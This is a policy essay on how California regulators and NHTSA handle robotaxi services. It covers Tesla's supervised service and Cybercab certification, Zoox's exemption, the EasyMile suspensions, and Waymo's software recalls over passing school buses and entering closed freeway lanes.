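Tesla carries passengers in the San Francisco Bay Area in cars that use its Full Self-Driving (Supervised) software, with a human in the driver's seat. The legal question is whether the driver keeps the service outside California's rules for autonomous vehicles, though Tesla's critics also object to the name "Robotaxi" for a service with a driver.

Tesla has two relevant permits. One is a charter-party carrier permit, which it obtained from the CPUC in March 2025 and which any limousine company needs (Electrek, 2026). It allows Tesla to carry members of the public, paid or unpaid, but only in a vehicle that is not autonomous. The other is the DMV's permit to test autonomous vehicles with a safety driver, which Tesla has held since 2014, according to the department's statement in ABC7 News' *Tesla's Bay Area Robotaxi launch*. (So EVXL's *Tesla’s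 California “Robotaxi” Is a Limo Service, State Regulator Confirms* (2026) is mistaken in writing that Tesla has not applied for any DMV permit for autonomous vehicles.)

The testing permit does not allow fares, so Tesla may not charge for a ride in an autonomous vehicle, even with a driver on board. Its paid service is lawful only if the cars do not count as autonomous.

Tesla maintains that its cars are not autonomous vehicles under California law, citing the same exclusion that Uber relied on. It describes the software as Level 2, a category of driver assistance in which a human must supervise at all times. Tesla (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission in February that the driver decides when to switch the software on and off.

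The state has so far accepted this. When Tesla announced in July 2025 that it would open the service to employees' friends and families and to selected members of the public, the CPUC said that Tesla's charter permit allowed this in a non-autonomous vehicle. In March 2026 a senior CPUC official confirmed that it was not an autonomous vehicle service, Electrek reported. Tesla is therefore using a gap lawfully, and its California service does not belong in the same category as Uber's launch.

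Waymo asked the CPUC to require the same kind of quarterly reports from Level 2 passenger services as from autonomous ones with a driver. It also asked the commission to bar Level 2 services from calling themselves "driverless", "self-driving" or "robotaxi". Tesla (2025) accepted driver training and advance notice to passengers, but argued that the extra reporting would "conflate distinct technologies" and give the commission a lot of data of little value. It also argued that limits on names are unnecessary because California already prohibits misleading advertising.

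Waymo would benefit commercially from burdening a rival, but its argument has merit. If regulators want to know how well supervised software drives, the information is just as useful when the law calls the software driver assistance. The California Public Utilities Commission has not settled the matter. Its proposed *Track 1A Decision* (4 September 2026) covers exemptions, airports and the reinstatement of permits, among other things, but not Level 2 services.

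Tesla's argument is nearly the one that failed for Uber. One of the distinctions Smith drew in 2016 has weakened, because Tesla now uses the word "robotaxi" and its filings oppose a rule against doing so. The stronger remaining difference is that ordinary Tesla owners can use driver-assistance software on California's roads without a permit, so it would be odd to require one as soon as a professional driver uses it with a passenger in the back. Even so, Tesla can gain experience with paying passengers while reporting less than Waymo does, which is very similar to what Uber wanted.

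Tesla applies for driverless permits outside California. In August 2026 Nevada authorised it to run up to 5,000 fully autonomous vehicles in and around Las Vegas during the first year of its permit, according to the Nevada Department of Business & Industry's *Nevada Transportation Authority Approves Autonomous Vehicle Network Applications* (2026). So Tesla doesn't object to permits as such. It may be avoiding California's conditions, or its software may not yet be ready to meet them.

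### Changing the law as a business plan

In *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (2016), the law professors Jordan Barry and Elizabeth Pollman offer an explanation for why a company might launch first and argue afterwards. They use the term "regulatory entrepreneurship" for going into a business whose plan depends largely on getting the law changed. Companies have always lobbied, but mostly to protect businesses that were already legal, whereas a regulatory entrepreneur's business may be illegal when it starts.

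The method has three main parts. The company operates in a legal grey area or breaks the law. It tries to become "too big to ban" before regulators respond. If they do respond, it calls on its users to defend it.

Barry and Pollman's leading example is Uber's ride-hailing business. When New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, proposed limits on the company in 2015, Uber added a "de Blasio" button to its app that showed users a 25-minute wait for a car and then sent them to a petition. City hall received more than 20,000 emails in five days, and the mayor dropped the plan.

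Uber's self-driving launch resembled the start of this method. In its announcement, Uber acknowledged the debate over the permit, praised several other places as "pro technology", and hoped that California would take a similar view. But Uber had only 16 cars on the road, few enough to ban easily. After a week, hardly anyone depended on them, so Uber had no users to mobilise when the DMV acted, and San Francisco's mayor and cyclists' groups were openly critical. Uber eventually complied with the existing law.

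Uber may not have been mainly trying to change the law. If, as some suspect, it wanted to keep its takeover reports private, an exemption that nobody noticed would have suited it. Its months of quiet emails fit this motive better than its very public launch does. Perhaps Uber wanted the exemption first and campaigned publicly only when the DMV refused.

comma.ai is a poor fit for the theory. It didn't need a change in the law to sell its device, and when NHTSA asked questions, Hotz abandoned the product rather than rally his customers.

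Tesla fits the idea of regulatory entrepreneurship well in one respect, because it has fought state laws that force carmakers to sell through dealerships. Pollman still named Tesla as a notable example in The Regulatory Review's *On Startups and Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (2023). In the dispute over its California passenger service, though, Tesla is defending the current legal definition, while Waymo is asking for new rules. Tesla's position there looks more like ordinary defensive lobbying, which Barry and Pollman distinguish from regulatory entrepreneurship.

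This could change as the service grows. If the CPUC decides in a few years that supervised robotaxis need a special permit after all, it may have to impose the requirement on a service that many people in the Bay Area use every day. Tesla has already had more than a year to win regular passengers, compared with one week for Uber.

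## When the company certifies its own vehicle: Zoox and the Tesla Cybercab

Uber broke a rule that required a permit, but manufacturers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal standards, so NHTSA usually has no permit to refuse. This becomes a problem when a vehicle lacks the steering wheel, pedals and mirrors that the standards call for. The manufacturer can ask NHTSA for an exemption or declare that the vehicle already complies. Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, declared that its vehicle complied in 2022 and eventually withdrew the declaration. Tesla declared that the Cybercab complied in 2026 and was still running the cars seven weeks after NHTSA began to investigate.

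### What an exemption allows

An exemption lets a company put a limited number of vehicles on the road even though they fail one or more of the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS). A demonstration exemption covers testing the vehicle and showing it to the public. A commercial exemption also covers selling it or charging for rides. To get a commercial exemption, the company lists the standards its vehicle does not meet and argues that the vehicle is safe enough anyway. NHTSA invites public comment before it decides, and it can attach conditions.

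Zoox applied for a commercial exemption on 22 August 2025, according to PolicyRisk's *Self-Driving Cars Get Special Pass from Safety Rules* (2026). It asked to be excused from parts of eight standards for two years, for up to 2,500 vehicles in any 12 months. NHTSA took comments until 10 April 2026 and granted the exemption in July, between ten and eleven months after the application. The application went through a process that NHTSA had streamlined in 2025.

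The law limits an exemption to 2,500 vehicles a year, which is the main reason a company might prefer to declare that it needs no exemption. Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026) explains that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wants to build Cybercabs by the millions. At 2,500 a year, the first million would take 400 years. Nevada alone has authorised Tesla to run 5,000 autonomous vehicles in a single year, twice the federal limit.

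*Musk pushes regulatory limits with Tesla's Cybercab robotaxi service* (Roy, 2026) reports that Lars Moravy, Tesla's head of vehicle engineering, wrote on X in 2026 that the cap would not apply to the Cybercab but did not explain why.

Self-certification has other advantages over an exemption. An exemption expires, so the company has to apply again, and NHTSA can end it early. A company that certifies its own vehicle doesn't have to wait for approval or accept special conditions. But it takes a legal risk, because federal law forbids it to issue a certificate that, exercising reasonable care, it has reason to know is materially false or misleading.

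Tesla may also be too late to switch. NHTSA's general rules have limited exemptions to vehicles built on or after the date an exemption takes effect, so a new exemption would not cover the Cybercabs Tesla has already built. NHTSA (2026) has proposed removing this limit and took comments until 30 September.

### Zoox changes its mind

Zoox's vehicle has two bench seats that face each other and no driving controls. In 2022 the company certified it, saying it had designed the vehicle to meet the existing rules without exemptions or changes to the law. NHTSA doubted this and opened an investigation. According to Axios, the two sides were at an impasse for about two years before Zoox agreed to seek an exemption. The investigation ended in August 2025, with Zoox withdrawing its claim that the vehicle complied.

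Zoox could not charge for rides in the vehicle until it received the commercial exemption in July 2026, but it could carry passengers for free before then. In 2023 it began carrying its own employees on public roads in California under a state testing permit. When Zoox gave up its claim, NHTSA granted it a demonstration exemption. The next month Zoox opened free rides to the public in Las Vegas, and it later did the same in San Francisco.

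If Zoox's certification had been correct, no federal rule would have stopped it from selling rides in 2022. The company waited partly because it needed state permits and was still developing the vehicle. But it also chose not to build a business on a certification that NHTSA was investigating. This made NHTSA's job much easier, because the agency never had to prove in court that the vehicle broke the rules.

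NHTSA also made it easier for Zoox to concede. Its demonstration programme was open only to imported vehicles until 2025, when the agency extended it to American-built ones. That let Zoox give up the legal argument and get something useful in return on the same day. The agency won the argument about certification, but winning took about three years and a concession, so the case is weaker evidence of its power to compel companies than it first appears.

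### The Cybercab goes into service

Tesla started building the Cybercab in April 2026. It told NHTSA that it had certified the cars as meeting every applicable standard and planned to expand gradually after the Austin launch on 3 September. Dozens drove onto the city's streets on the first day, according to NOTUS's *Feds Open Probe Into Elon Musk's Autonomous Taxis* (2026).

NHTSA opened its inquiry that day as audit query AQ26002 and estimated that it covers 1,000 vehicles (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). An audit query reviews how a company reached its conclusions. A week later, NHTSA sent Tesla a special order. *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell* (Lambert, 2026) describes an audit query as a request and a special order as a legal demand.

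NHTSA's *Special Order Directed to Tesla, Inc* (2026), dated 10 September, contains 21 requests. A Tesla officer had to swear that the answers were complete and correct, and the company faced fines of up to about $139 million if they were not. NHTSA asked which standards Tesla thought applied to the car, how it had decided this, and how it had established that the car complied with each one. It asked specifically about items such as the gear indicator, turn signals and mirrors. It also demanded any evidence that the cars did not comply, including results from tests that Tesla had dismissed as invalid.

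The original deadline for Tesla's reply was 30 September. Tesla asked for eight more weeks, and NHTSA gave it until 30 October. Tesla replied, but the public version is one sentence: "The entirety of this file is confidential business information." *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reported the reply on 6 November.

The extra month did Tesla very little harm, because its cars could keep carrying passengers while its lawyers worked. Under a system of prior approval, the cars would have stayed parked for that month. Confidentiality also helps Tesla more than it would help an applicant for an exemption. When Zoox applied, NHTSA published a notice and anyone could object, but nobody outside NHTSA and Tesla can check Tesla's reasoning about the Cybercab.

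Tesla acted as if it did not expect to have to stop. On 21 October, its executives told analysts that the Cybercab service would expand to Dallas in November and that they hoped to deliver the first cars to customers by the end of the year. Tesla's robotaxi network then included both Cybercabs and Model Ys, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Aiming Sell Cybercab Robotaxis by End of Year Despite Federal Probe* (2026).

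On 9 October, NHTSA also began evaluating a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis, both Model Ys and Cybercabs, exceed the speed limit in active school zones. The petitioner supplied links to three videos. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists no crashes or injuries, and the agency must first decide whether to grant the petition. Neither the evaluation nor the special order required Tesla to take any cars off the road.

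### Does a car without a driver need a brake pedal?

FMVSS 135, the brake standard for cars and light trucks, has been in force since 1995, according to Crowell's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The standard requires that the service brakes, which a driver uses to slow down and stop, "be activated by means of a foot control."

Tesla could argue that this sentence does not apply to the Cybercab. Lambert expects that to be the core of its defence, and NHTSA's tenth request asks about it directly. The argument would go roughly like this:

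1. The standard requires a foot control so that a human driver can brake reliably.
2. In a Cybercab, software operates the brakes and nobody on board drives.
3. A pedal would therefore add no safety, and a passenger might step on it by mistake.
4. A rule should not apply to a kind of car that its authors never considered and in which it serves no purpose.
5. The law requires a car to meet all *applicable* standards, so the Cybercab can comply without a pedal.

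NHTSA more or less agrees with the third step. In June 2026 it proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for vehicles that no human will ever drive, while keeping the limits on stopping distance. In NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs*, the agency's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, spoke of "tearing down pointless barriers".

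The fourth step is much weaker. The sentence makes no exception for driverless cars, and federal regulations apply the standard to passenger cars. The June proposal also counts against Tesla, because NHTSA would not need to remove the requirement from these vehicles if it had never covered them. Federal Register (2026) contains a similar proposal from March to exclude vehicles without manual controls from the rule about displaying the gear. Zoox also asked for an exemption from part of FMVSS 135, which it would not have needed if the standard did not apply to cars like its own.

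NHTSA has also long held this view. In February 2016 it told Google that it would treat driving software as the "driver" under some standards, but that it could not waive the requirement for a foot-operated brake through interpretation. Carscoops' *NHTSA Wants Tesla To Explain What Made Cybercab Street Legal* reports that NHTSA reminded Tesla in the special order that a manufacturer cannot certify compliance with this requirement without a foot-operated service brake.

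Michael Brooks, head of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, told Roy that no "reasonable interpretation" of the standards would allow the Cybercab to comply. He is probably right about the brake rule. Tesla's best reply is that NHTSA's proposal only clarifies what the standard always meant. NHTSA (2026) says the change would "distinguish how regulations apply" to vehicles with and without manual controls, which a lawyer could present as a clarification. But that is weak support for ignoring the words "foot control".

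Tesla might instead argue that the Cybercab had a pedal when Tesla certified it. NHTSA asked whether a person can drive the car using temporary controls, and whether Tesla relied on such controls for its certification. If Tesla attached a pedal, certified the car and then removed the pedal before letting passengers in, it would have to explain why this did not break another federal rule that forbids manufacturers from disabling required safety equipment. NHTSA has not established that Tesla did any of this. The two defences are also hard to combine, since a company that believed the pedal requirement did not apply would have little reason to fit one.

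Tesla comes close to deploying first under the definition used for Uber. NHTSA had made clear that a car without a foot brake needs an exemption, and Tesla put the Cybercab into service without an exemption. Some doubt remains because NHTSA has not made a formal finding against the Cybercab.

Certification has little to do with whether the car drives well. Tesla could meet the foot-control requirement by installing a working pedal, but that would not make the software any better at recognising a child in the road. Bryant Walker Smith, the legal scholar who rejected Uber's argument in 2016, told Roy that no public information suggested Tesla was close to safely running a car without conventional controls over a wide range of conditions. Tesla claims that its software is up to ten times safer than human drivers. This disagreement matters most to passengers, but the certification inquiry cannot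 settle it.

### How NHTSA could force the cars off the road

NHTSA cannot withdraw its approval of the Cybercab, because it never gave any. If Tesla's answers do not persuade it and Tesla will not back down, it has to build a case:

1. NHTSA makes an initial decision that the cars do not comply, publishes it, and gives Tesla a chance to respond with evidence and arguments.
2. If NHTSA still thinks the cars do not comply, it makes a final decision and orders Tesla to notify owners and remedy the problem. For a missing pedal, this could mean fitting one, replacing the cars or buying them back.
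3. If Tesla refuses, the Justice Department can sue. A federal court can then enforce the order and forbid further sales, but the government has to prove that the cars break the standard.

Three former senior NHTSA officials told Roy that a dispute over the Cybercab could end up in court. One of them added that the agency "has not always won these cases".

NHTSA lost an important case to Chrysler in 1998. It had ordered the company to recall cars whose seat belt anchorages failed a federal strength test. Chrysler and NHTSA's contractor had placed the test equipment in different positions, and the standard did not make clear which was right. A federal appeals court threw out the recall order because NHTSA had not given Chrysler fair notice of what the standard required.

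Tesla could try the same argument, but it would have a harder time. The standard Chrysler faced had a real gap, while the term "foot control" is very clear. Tesla could also learn from the letter to Google and the Zoox dispute. If a court decided the brake question today, NHTSA would probably win.

But Tesla may not need to win if the dispute lasts long enough. Koopman told Roy that Tesla could "flood the market" with Cybercabs under a creative reading of the rules, and that regulators might need years to resolve the matter. During that time NHTSA may well remove the requirements it is trying to enforce. When NHTSA opened the inquiry, it had already begun work on eight changes to its standards, which it hoped to finish "in the coming months". The comment period on the brake proposal had closed on 26 August, eight days before the launch in Austin.

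Suppose NHTSA completes the brake rule in spring 2027 while still arguing with Tesla about cars built in 2026. It would be asking a court to act against those cars for lacking a pedal that identical cars from the same factory could lawfully omit. NHTSA might still have a good legal case, but much less reason to spend years on it.

The investigation may still be restraining Tesla. Claims Journal reports that Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, told analysts in October that the company was trying to make sure it had all the regulatory approvals to deploy Cybercabs as fast as it could build them. This suggests that Tesla's managers see the unsettled rules as a limit on growth, even if they have kept the service running. If Tesla starts selling the cars to the public, an adverse finding would also cost it more, because it would owe private owners a remedy as well as having to deal with its own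 fleet.

### EasyMile, and whether size explains the difference

NHTSA moves much faster when it has granted a permission. EasyMile, a French company, makes small driverless shuttles that did not meet American standards, but NHTSA had allowed their temporary import for testing and demonstration. In February 2020, a shuttle in Columbus, Ohio, stopped suddenly and a passenger fell from a seat. Within a week, NHTSA suspended passenger service on EasyMile's shuttles in ten states. The company later resumed service with seat belts and other precautions.

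NHTSA had used the same power in October 2018, when Transdev, a transport operator, was carrying schoolchildren in Florida in an EasyMile shuttle. The service ended after NHTSA told Transdev to stop because its permission covered only testing and demonstration.

In both cases, NHTSA did not have to prove in court that the shuttle broke a safety standard, because everyone already agreed that it did. That was why the company had needed permission. But whether the Cybercab breaks a standard is in dispute.

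EasyMile was also a small company, and Tesla's market value was about $1.4 trillion at the time of the Cybercab launch. Perhaps small companies simply obey regulators and giant ones don't. The cases so far make it possible to separate the two explanations, at least roughly:

| | Small company | Large company, or one with a rich owner |
|---|---|---|
| A regulator had granted a permission | EasyMile stopped carrying passengers | Cruise stopped its driverless service; Waymo stopped driverless freeway trips |
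| The company needed no permission, or said it needed none | comma.ai cancelled its product the day after receiving a letter | Zoox gave up its claim after about three years; Tesla kept operating |

When a regulator could suspend a company's permission to operate, the large companies stopped much as the small one did. General Motors could easily have paid for a long legal fight over Cruise, but the cars would have stayed parked while it fought. Size made a big difference only when the regulator had no such permission to suspend. Zoox and Tesla could afford to defend their products, while comma.ai could not, even though NHTSA had proved nothing against it.

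So the legal burden seems to matter more than size, and it matters most for companies that can afford a dispute. A reluctant frontier AI developer could almost certainly afford one.

These are only a handful of cases, and they differ in other ways. NHTSA had a reason to hurry in Columbus, where a passenger had fallen, but nobody had reported an injury involving a Cybercab when the agency opened that inquiry. Uber does not fit neatly into the table, since it claimed to need no permission and California still stopped it in a week, using the registrations that its cars did need.

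Zoox gave in and Tesla has not, partly because Zoox could manage for a while with 2,500 vehicles a year, while Tesla's plans require far more. Tesla has also had less time to reconsider. Money doesn't explain the difference, because Amazon, which owns Zoox, could have paid for as many lawyers as Tesla can. General Motors was more cautious than either company. In 2024 it ended work on the Origin, a vehicle without conventional controls, partly because of uncertainty about the rules, according to TTNews. NHTSA would have struggled to enforce the standard quickly, but the standard still helped discourage GM, which did not want to test it.

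Politics may affect how hard NHTSA pushes Tesla from here, but the agency would have had to start with the same slow procedure under any president. The Trump administration wants more driverless cars on the road, and Moravy has described "a great relationship" between Tesla and NHTSA's administrator, according to Axios. An agency that shares a company's goals may be slow to punish it whatever the law allows. But NHTSA opened the Cybercab inquiry within hours and issued the special order within a week, and an agency trying to avoid the case would not have moved that fast. The Zoox investigation also dragged on under both the Biden and Trump administrations.

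## Recalls and software fixes

The Cybercab dispute is about whether a car meets federal standards, which do not cover how well its software drives. NHTSA deals with dangerous driving software mainly through recalls. In a recall, the manufacturer formally notifies NHTSA that its product has a safety defect or breaches a standard, and must then provide a remedy. For a driverless car, the remedy is often new software.

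Waymo filed at least five recalls between December 2025 and November 2026. Two of them concerned cars driving into closed freeway lanes, and Waymo filed the second less than five months after it finished installing its fix for the first.

### From a complaint to a remedy

A recall can involve seven steps, though many recalls skip the engineering analysis and the recall request.

| Step | What happens | Who has to act |
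|---|---|---|
| Complaint or crash | NHTSA learns of a possible defect from owners, crash reports or the news | Nobody: NHTSA can choose not to investigate |
| Preliminary evaluation | NHTSA's defect investigators collect records and question the company | The company must answer |
| Engineering analysis | The investigators run tests and study the fault in more detail | The company must answer |
| Recall request | NHTSA asks the company in writing to recall the product | Nobody: the company can refuse |
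| Defect report | The company describes the defect, the affected vehicles and the remedy | The company must file within five working days of deciding that a safety defect exists |
| Remedy | The company repairs or replaces the product, or refunds the price | The company must do this, normally free of charge |
| Recall query | NHTSA investigates whether the remedy worked | The company must answer, but NHTSA need not open a query |

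If a company refuses a recall request, NHTSA has to use the same slow procedure it would need against the Cybercab, which could end in court. Few companies let a dispute get that far, because a public fight over a safety defect is bad for business and a company that loses has to carry out the recall anyway.

That is why companies call nearly all recalls voluntary. In June 2026 Waymo said it had "decided to file a voluntary software recall", in a statement quoted by EVwire. In a letter acknowledging the recall, NHTSA said it "will be conducted pursuant to Federal law". Both descriptions are accurate, because nobody had ordered Waymo to file, but once it decided that its software had a safety defect, the law required it to report and remedy the defect.

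So a company mainly controls when it decides that a defect exists. Waymo's safety board discussed that problem on 1 June, asked for more information, and decided on a recall on 8 June. The report to NHTSA is dated 12 June, within the five working days allowed, although the incidents that prompted it were more than three weeks old. A company can't put off the decision forever, because NHTSA can seek a fine for a late recall.

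A voluntary recall can also follow a lot of pressure from the regulator. In January 2023 NHTSA asked Tesla to recall its Full Self-Driving Beta software, which could let cars roll through stop signs and go straight from a turn-only lane. Tesla disagreed with the agency's assessment but recalled about 363,000 vehicles the next month.

### Installing a fix and curing the fault

In an ordinary recall, the manufacturer writes to owners and asks them to take their cars to a dealer. Many never do, so some defective cars stay on the road for years. Waymo owns all of its cars and sends them new software over the air. It updated 3,067 vehicles in 12 days in November 2025, and 3,871 in 13 days in June 2026. Regulators usually judge a recall's progress by the share of vehicles that have received the remedy, and by that measure both recalls were 100% complete.

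A recall works well when a replacement part can fix the defect. If a brake hose cracks, a stronger hose will normally solve the problem, and an engineer can test the new hose before anyone fits it. But driving software has to handle more situations than anyone can list, so a change that makes a car respond correctly to one arrangement of cones may not work for a slightly different one, and it may make the car worse at something else.

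One of Tesla's software recalls posed a further difficulty because the fix had to change how drivers behaved. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million vehicles over Autopilot, which steers and controls speed while a human supervises. NHTSA had spent more than two years investigating crashes, many of them into parked emergency vehicles, and concluded that Tesla did too little to keep drivers attentive. Tesla's update added more prominent warnings and locked drivers out of Autopilot if they repeatedly ignored them.

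In April 2024 NHTSA opened a query into that remedy. Drivers of updated cars were still crashing, and owners had to opt in to part of the fix and could easily reverse it. In October 2025 NHTSA began investigating about 2.9 million Teslas after reports that Full Self-Driving had run red lights and entered the wrong lanes. These may be different faults from the intersection problems that led to a recall in 2023, but they suggest that the recall did not solve the broader problem of driving through intersections safely.

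Some software fixes seem to work. In May 2025 Waymo recalled about 1,200 vehicles that could hit gates and chains. It had already installed new software, and NHTSA closed its investigation two months later. Gates are an easier problem than school buses, because the car only has to avoid hitting a gate, while for a school bus it also has to determine what the flashing lights require and for how long.

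### Waymo's cars keep passing school buses

In its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced its school-bus fault to a software release dated 20 August 2025. Waymo already designed its cars not to block priority vehicles, including school buses. The release changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. After that, the software sometimes classed a car that had stopped for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and the car drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing.

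Waymo could update its whole fleet quickly, which also let it spread a new fault quickly. By mid-September most of its driverless cars had the faulty release, and Waymo later traced the first known incident to 22 September. According to NHTSA, a car in Atlanta stopped for a bus, then drove around the front of it, near students who were getting off, and passed the extended stop arm on the other side. The agency opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October after a media report.

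Waymo moved much faster than its regulator. Its engineers found the cause in October, and it installed a fix on every affected car between 5 and 17 November. NHTSA sent its formal questions, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), on 3 December. When Waymo filed the recall a week later, it had already done the work the recall required.

After documenting 19 cases of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses, the school district in Austin, Texas, asked the company to stop operating at the times when students usually travel to and from school. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025), an email of 24 November, NHTSA official Tanya Topka asked Waymo whether it had done so or planned to, but she did not order it to. Waymo declined to suspend service. It believed its recent fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

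Waymo vehicles still passed school buses illegally in at least three incidents after 17 November, according to Austin officials cited by The Washington Times (2025). By mid-January the school district had counted 24 violations in total, School Transportation News reported in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The National Transportation Safety Board, a separate federal agency that investigates accidents and makes recommendations, opened its own investigation, which covers incidents on 12 and 14 January.

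On 6 November 2026, almost a year after Waymo finished installing the fix, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The agency wrote that "a majority" of the incidents it identified in its earlier evaluation happened after 17 November 2025. It will examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The total number of incidents is confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), which draws on the agency's document.

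The majority of incidents coming after the fix is not necessarily as bad for Waymo as it sounds, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before the fix, and the period after it was much longer. Suppose Waymo's cars passed 20 stopped buses in those two months and 30 in the next ten. Most of the incidents would have come after the fix, but the monthly rate would have fallen from ten to three. Austin's figures are consistent with some improvement, since the district's count rose by only five in about seven weeks that included the winter holidays. Without the confidential total and the dates, nobody outside NHTSA and Waymo can work out the rate.

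Even so, the lower rate did not mean the problem was fixed. Waymo had described a specific mistake with a specific cause, and had told NHTSA that every car had the remedy. If its cars kept passing buses, either the fix had failed or the recall had missed other causes, and the danger to children getting off a bus was the same in both cases.

Bot Mutiny quotes Waymo's reply that it has made significant improvements and has "received no citations since March". This is encouraging, but citations are a poor way to count these incidents. Waymo knew of only 12 related citations when it filed the recall, although Austin alone had documented 19 violations. The schools were also closed for the summer for part of the time since March. If the fault has been fixed, a later update probably did more to fix it than the one Waymo reported as the remedy.

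### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began offering freeway rides in November 2025, and its trouble with roadworks started the following spring. Waymo's amended recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), gives the dates up to July, and *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives those of the later incidents.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
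| 11 and 19 April | Six cars in Phoenix drive past ramp closure signs into planned roadworks. Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has changed its operating procedures |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into lanes with active construction |
| 19 May | Waymo stops driverless freeway trips |
| 8 June | Waymo decides to recall 3,871 vehicles |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo installs new software |
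| 25 June | Waymo's cars begin returning to freeways |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more incidents in closed lanes |
| 9 November | Three more |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |
| 19 November | Waymo files two more recalls |

Waymo thought it had dealt with the problem twice, in April and in June. The April measures were operational and concerned planned closures, so they could hardly have helped in May, when the cars failed to recognise roadworks or gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards. The much broader June remedy was supposed to improve recognition of construction zones, give them higher priority, and slow the car down if it detected that it might be in one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered a zone.

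Waymo recalled the software in June because cars might enter freeway construction zones and drive at speed there, and again in November because cars might enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it. On a generous reading, each fix worked on the mistake that prompted it, and the cars then entered closed lanes because of a different mistake. The two descriptions overlap so heavily that the separate recall numbers are weak evidence for that reading. Waymo's return to the freeways came 98 days before the start of October, so the remedy may have reduced the incidents for a while, but it didn't end them.

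The incidents also came in clusters, such as the seven on 18 May. When hundreds of cars run the same software, one after another can make the same mistake at a confusing closure until somebody intervenes, whereas one human driver misreading a row of cones is little guide to what the next driver will do. This makes a rare fault more dangerous than its average rate suggests, although a company that is watching closely also gets an early warning.

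One of the November recalls concerned intersections where police or other emergency staff direct traffic by hand. Waymo filed it after a collision in which a car followed an officer's directions and the officer was then temporarily out of view. The company completed the software fix on 6 November, 13 days before it filed the recall, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

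Waymo had no final remedy when it filed the recall over closed lanes. On 30 November it was still working on one and keeping its cars off freeways in the meantime. It reported no collisions or injuries in the closed-lane incidents. The November recalls each appear to cover 4,488 vehicles, which Rivers describes as the whole driverless fleet. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report of 3,871, but that is the number from June and probably a mix-up.

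Waymo had used a similar interim remedy before. In the spring of 2026 it recalled 3,791 vehicles (*Ads software may allow vehicle to drive onto a flooded roadway*, 2026) because a car might slow for standing water on faster roads and then drive into it. Waymo tightened its limits on operating in bad weather and updated its maps while it looked for a proper fix. NHTSA replied that Waymo had to amend its report to describe the remedy.

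Keeping driverless cars out of situations their software handles dangerously, such as freeway driving, may be the most reliable remedy. The company doesn't have to understand the fault completely, and the regulator can check from outside whether the cars are on the freeway. A manufacturer of privately owned cars could not easily do the same, since its customers would object if they couldn't use their cars on the freeway. But a driverless car company loses business while its cars are off the freeway, which gives it a strong reason to declare the problem solved.

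### What a recall adds

Waymo's recalls created a public record and a legal duty to remedy the defects, which is the usual argument for recalls. But Waymo also designed the remedies and kept operating in the meantime. That is the usual complaint about recalls, and it matters more if the aim is to stop dangerous driving.

The public record is valuable because it includes facts that Waymo had commercial reasons to keep quiet about. The recall filings show that a software release caused the school-bus fault, and that Waymo had restricted freeway driving in April, a month before the incidents in the Bay Area. The record also helps other regulators, since California can suspend cars whose driving software is under an open federal recall.

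But the company writes most of the record. In the school-bus and construction-zone filings, Waymo left the box for the defect's cause empty, though it explained the causes elsewhere in both. It described each remedy in a few sentences and gave no test results. Before deciding on the recall, its safety board considered how often human drivers illegally pass school buses, but Waymo included no figures for that comparison. An outside engineer could learn from these filings what Waymo tried to fix, but not whether the fixes worked.

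The legal duty had less effect than it might seem. By the time it filed the recall, Waymo believed it had already fixed the school-bus software. It also stopped freeway trips 20 days before deciding on the June recall, so that recall can't have caused the pause. Perhaps Waymo acted quickly because it knew that NHTSA could investigate and that a recall was likely. That would be an effect of the recall system, but it is hard to separate from Waymo's own wish to avoid hitting road workers.

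The duty matters more after a remedy has failed. Because Waymo had formally declared a defect and a remedy, NHTSA could open a query into whether the remedy worked, and it can press for a new or wider recall if it did not. NHTSA did not open the query until 331 days after Waymo filed the school-bus recall, and the cars could drive past schools throughout that time.

NHTSA did not have to approve the remedy. In the 17 June version of its construction-zone recall filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (NHTSA, 2026), Waymo promised "software improvements" and "additional operational protocols". It filed a fuller description on 2 July, a week after its cars had begun returning to the freeways. Waymo may well have told NHTSA more in private, since it says it had notified federal and state regulators of the problem. But federal law did not require it to get anyone's agreement before resuming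 freeway driving, and the incidents that autumn suggest that someone should have questioned the remedy more closely.

The complaint that companies keep operating is not always fair, since Waymo twice stopped its freeway trips. The school buses are a better test, because an outside authority asked for a pause and Waymo refused. The Austin school district wanted Waymo's cars off the road only while students were travelling to and from school, so the company would have lost a few hours of business a day. Waymo could argue that human drivers pass school buses too, and that some of its passengers would have switched to human-driven cars. That is a fair point about the average ride, but Waymo could not yet know that its fix worked, the people at risk were children, and its cars kept passing buses. The district was right to ask, but neither it nor NHTSA could quickly make Waymo agree.

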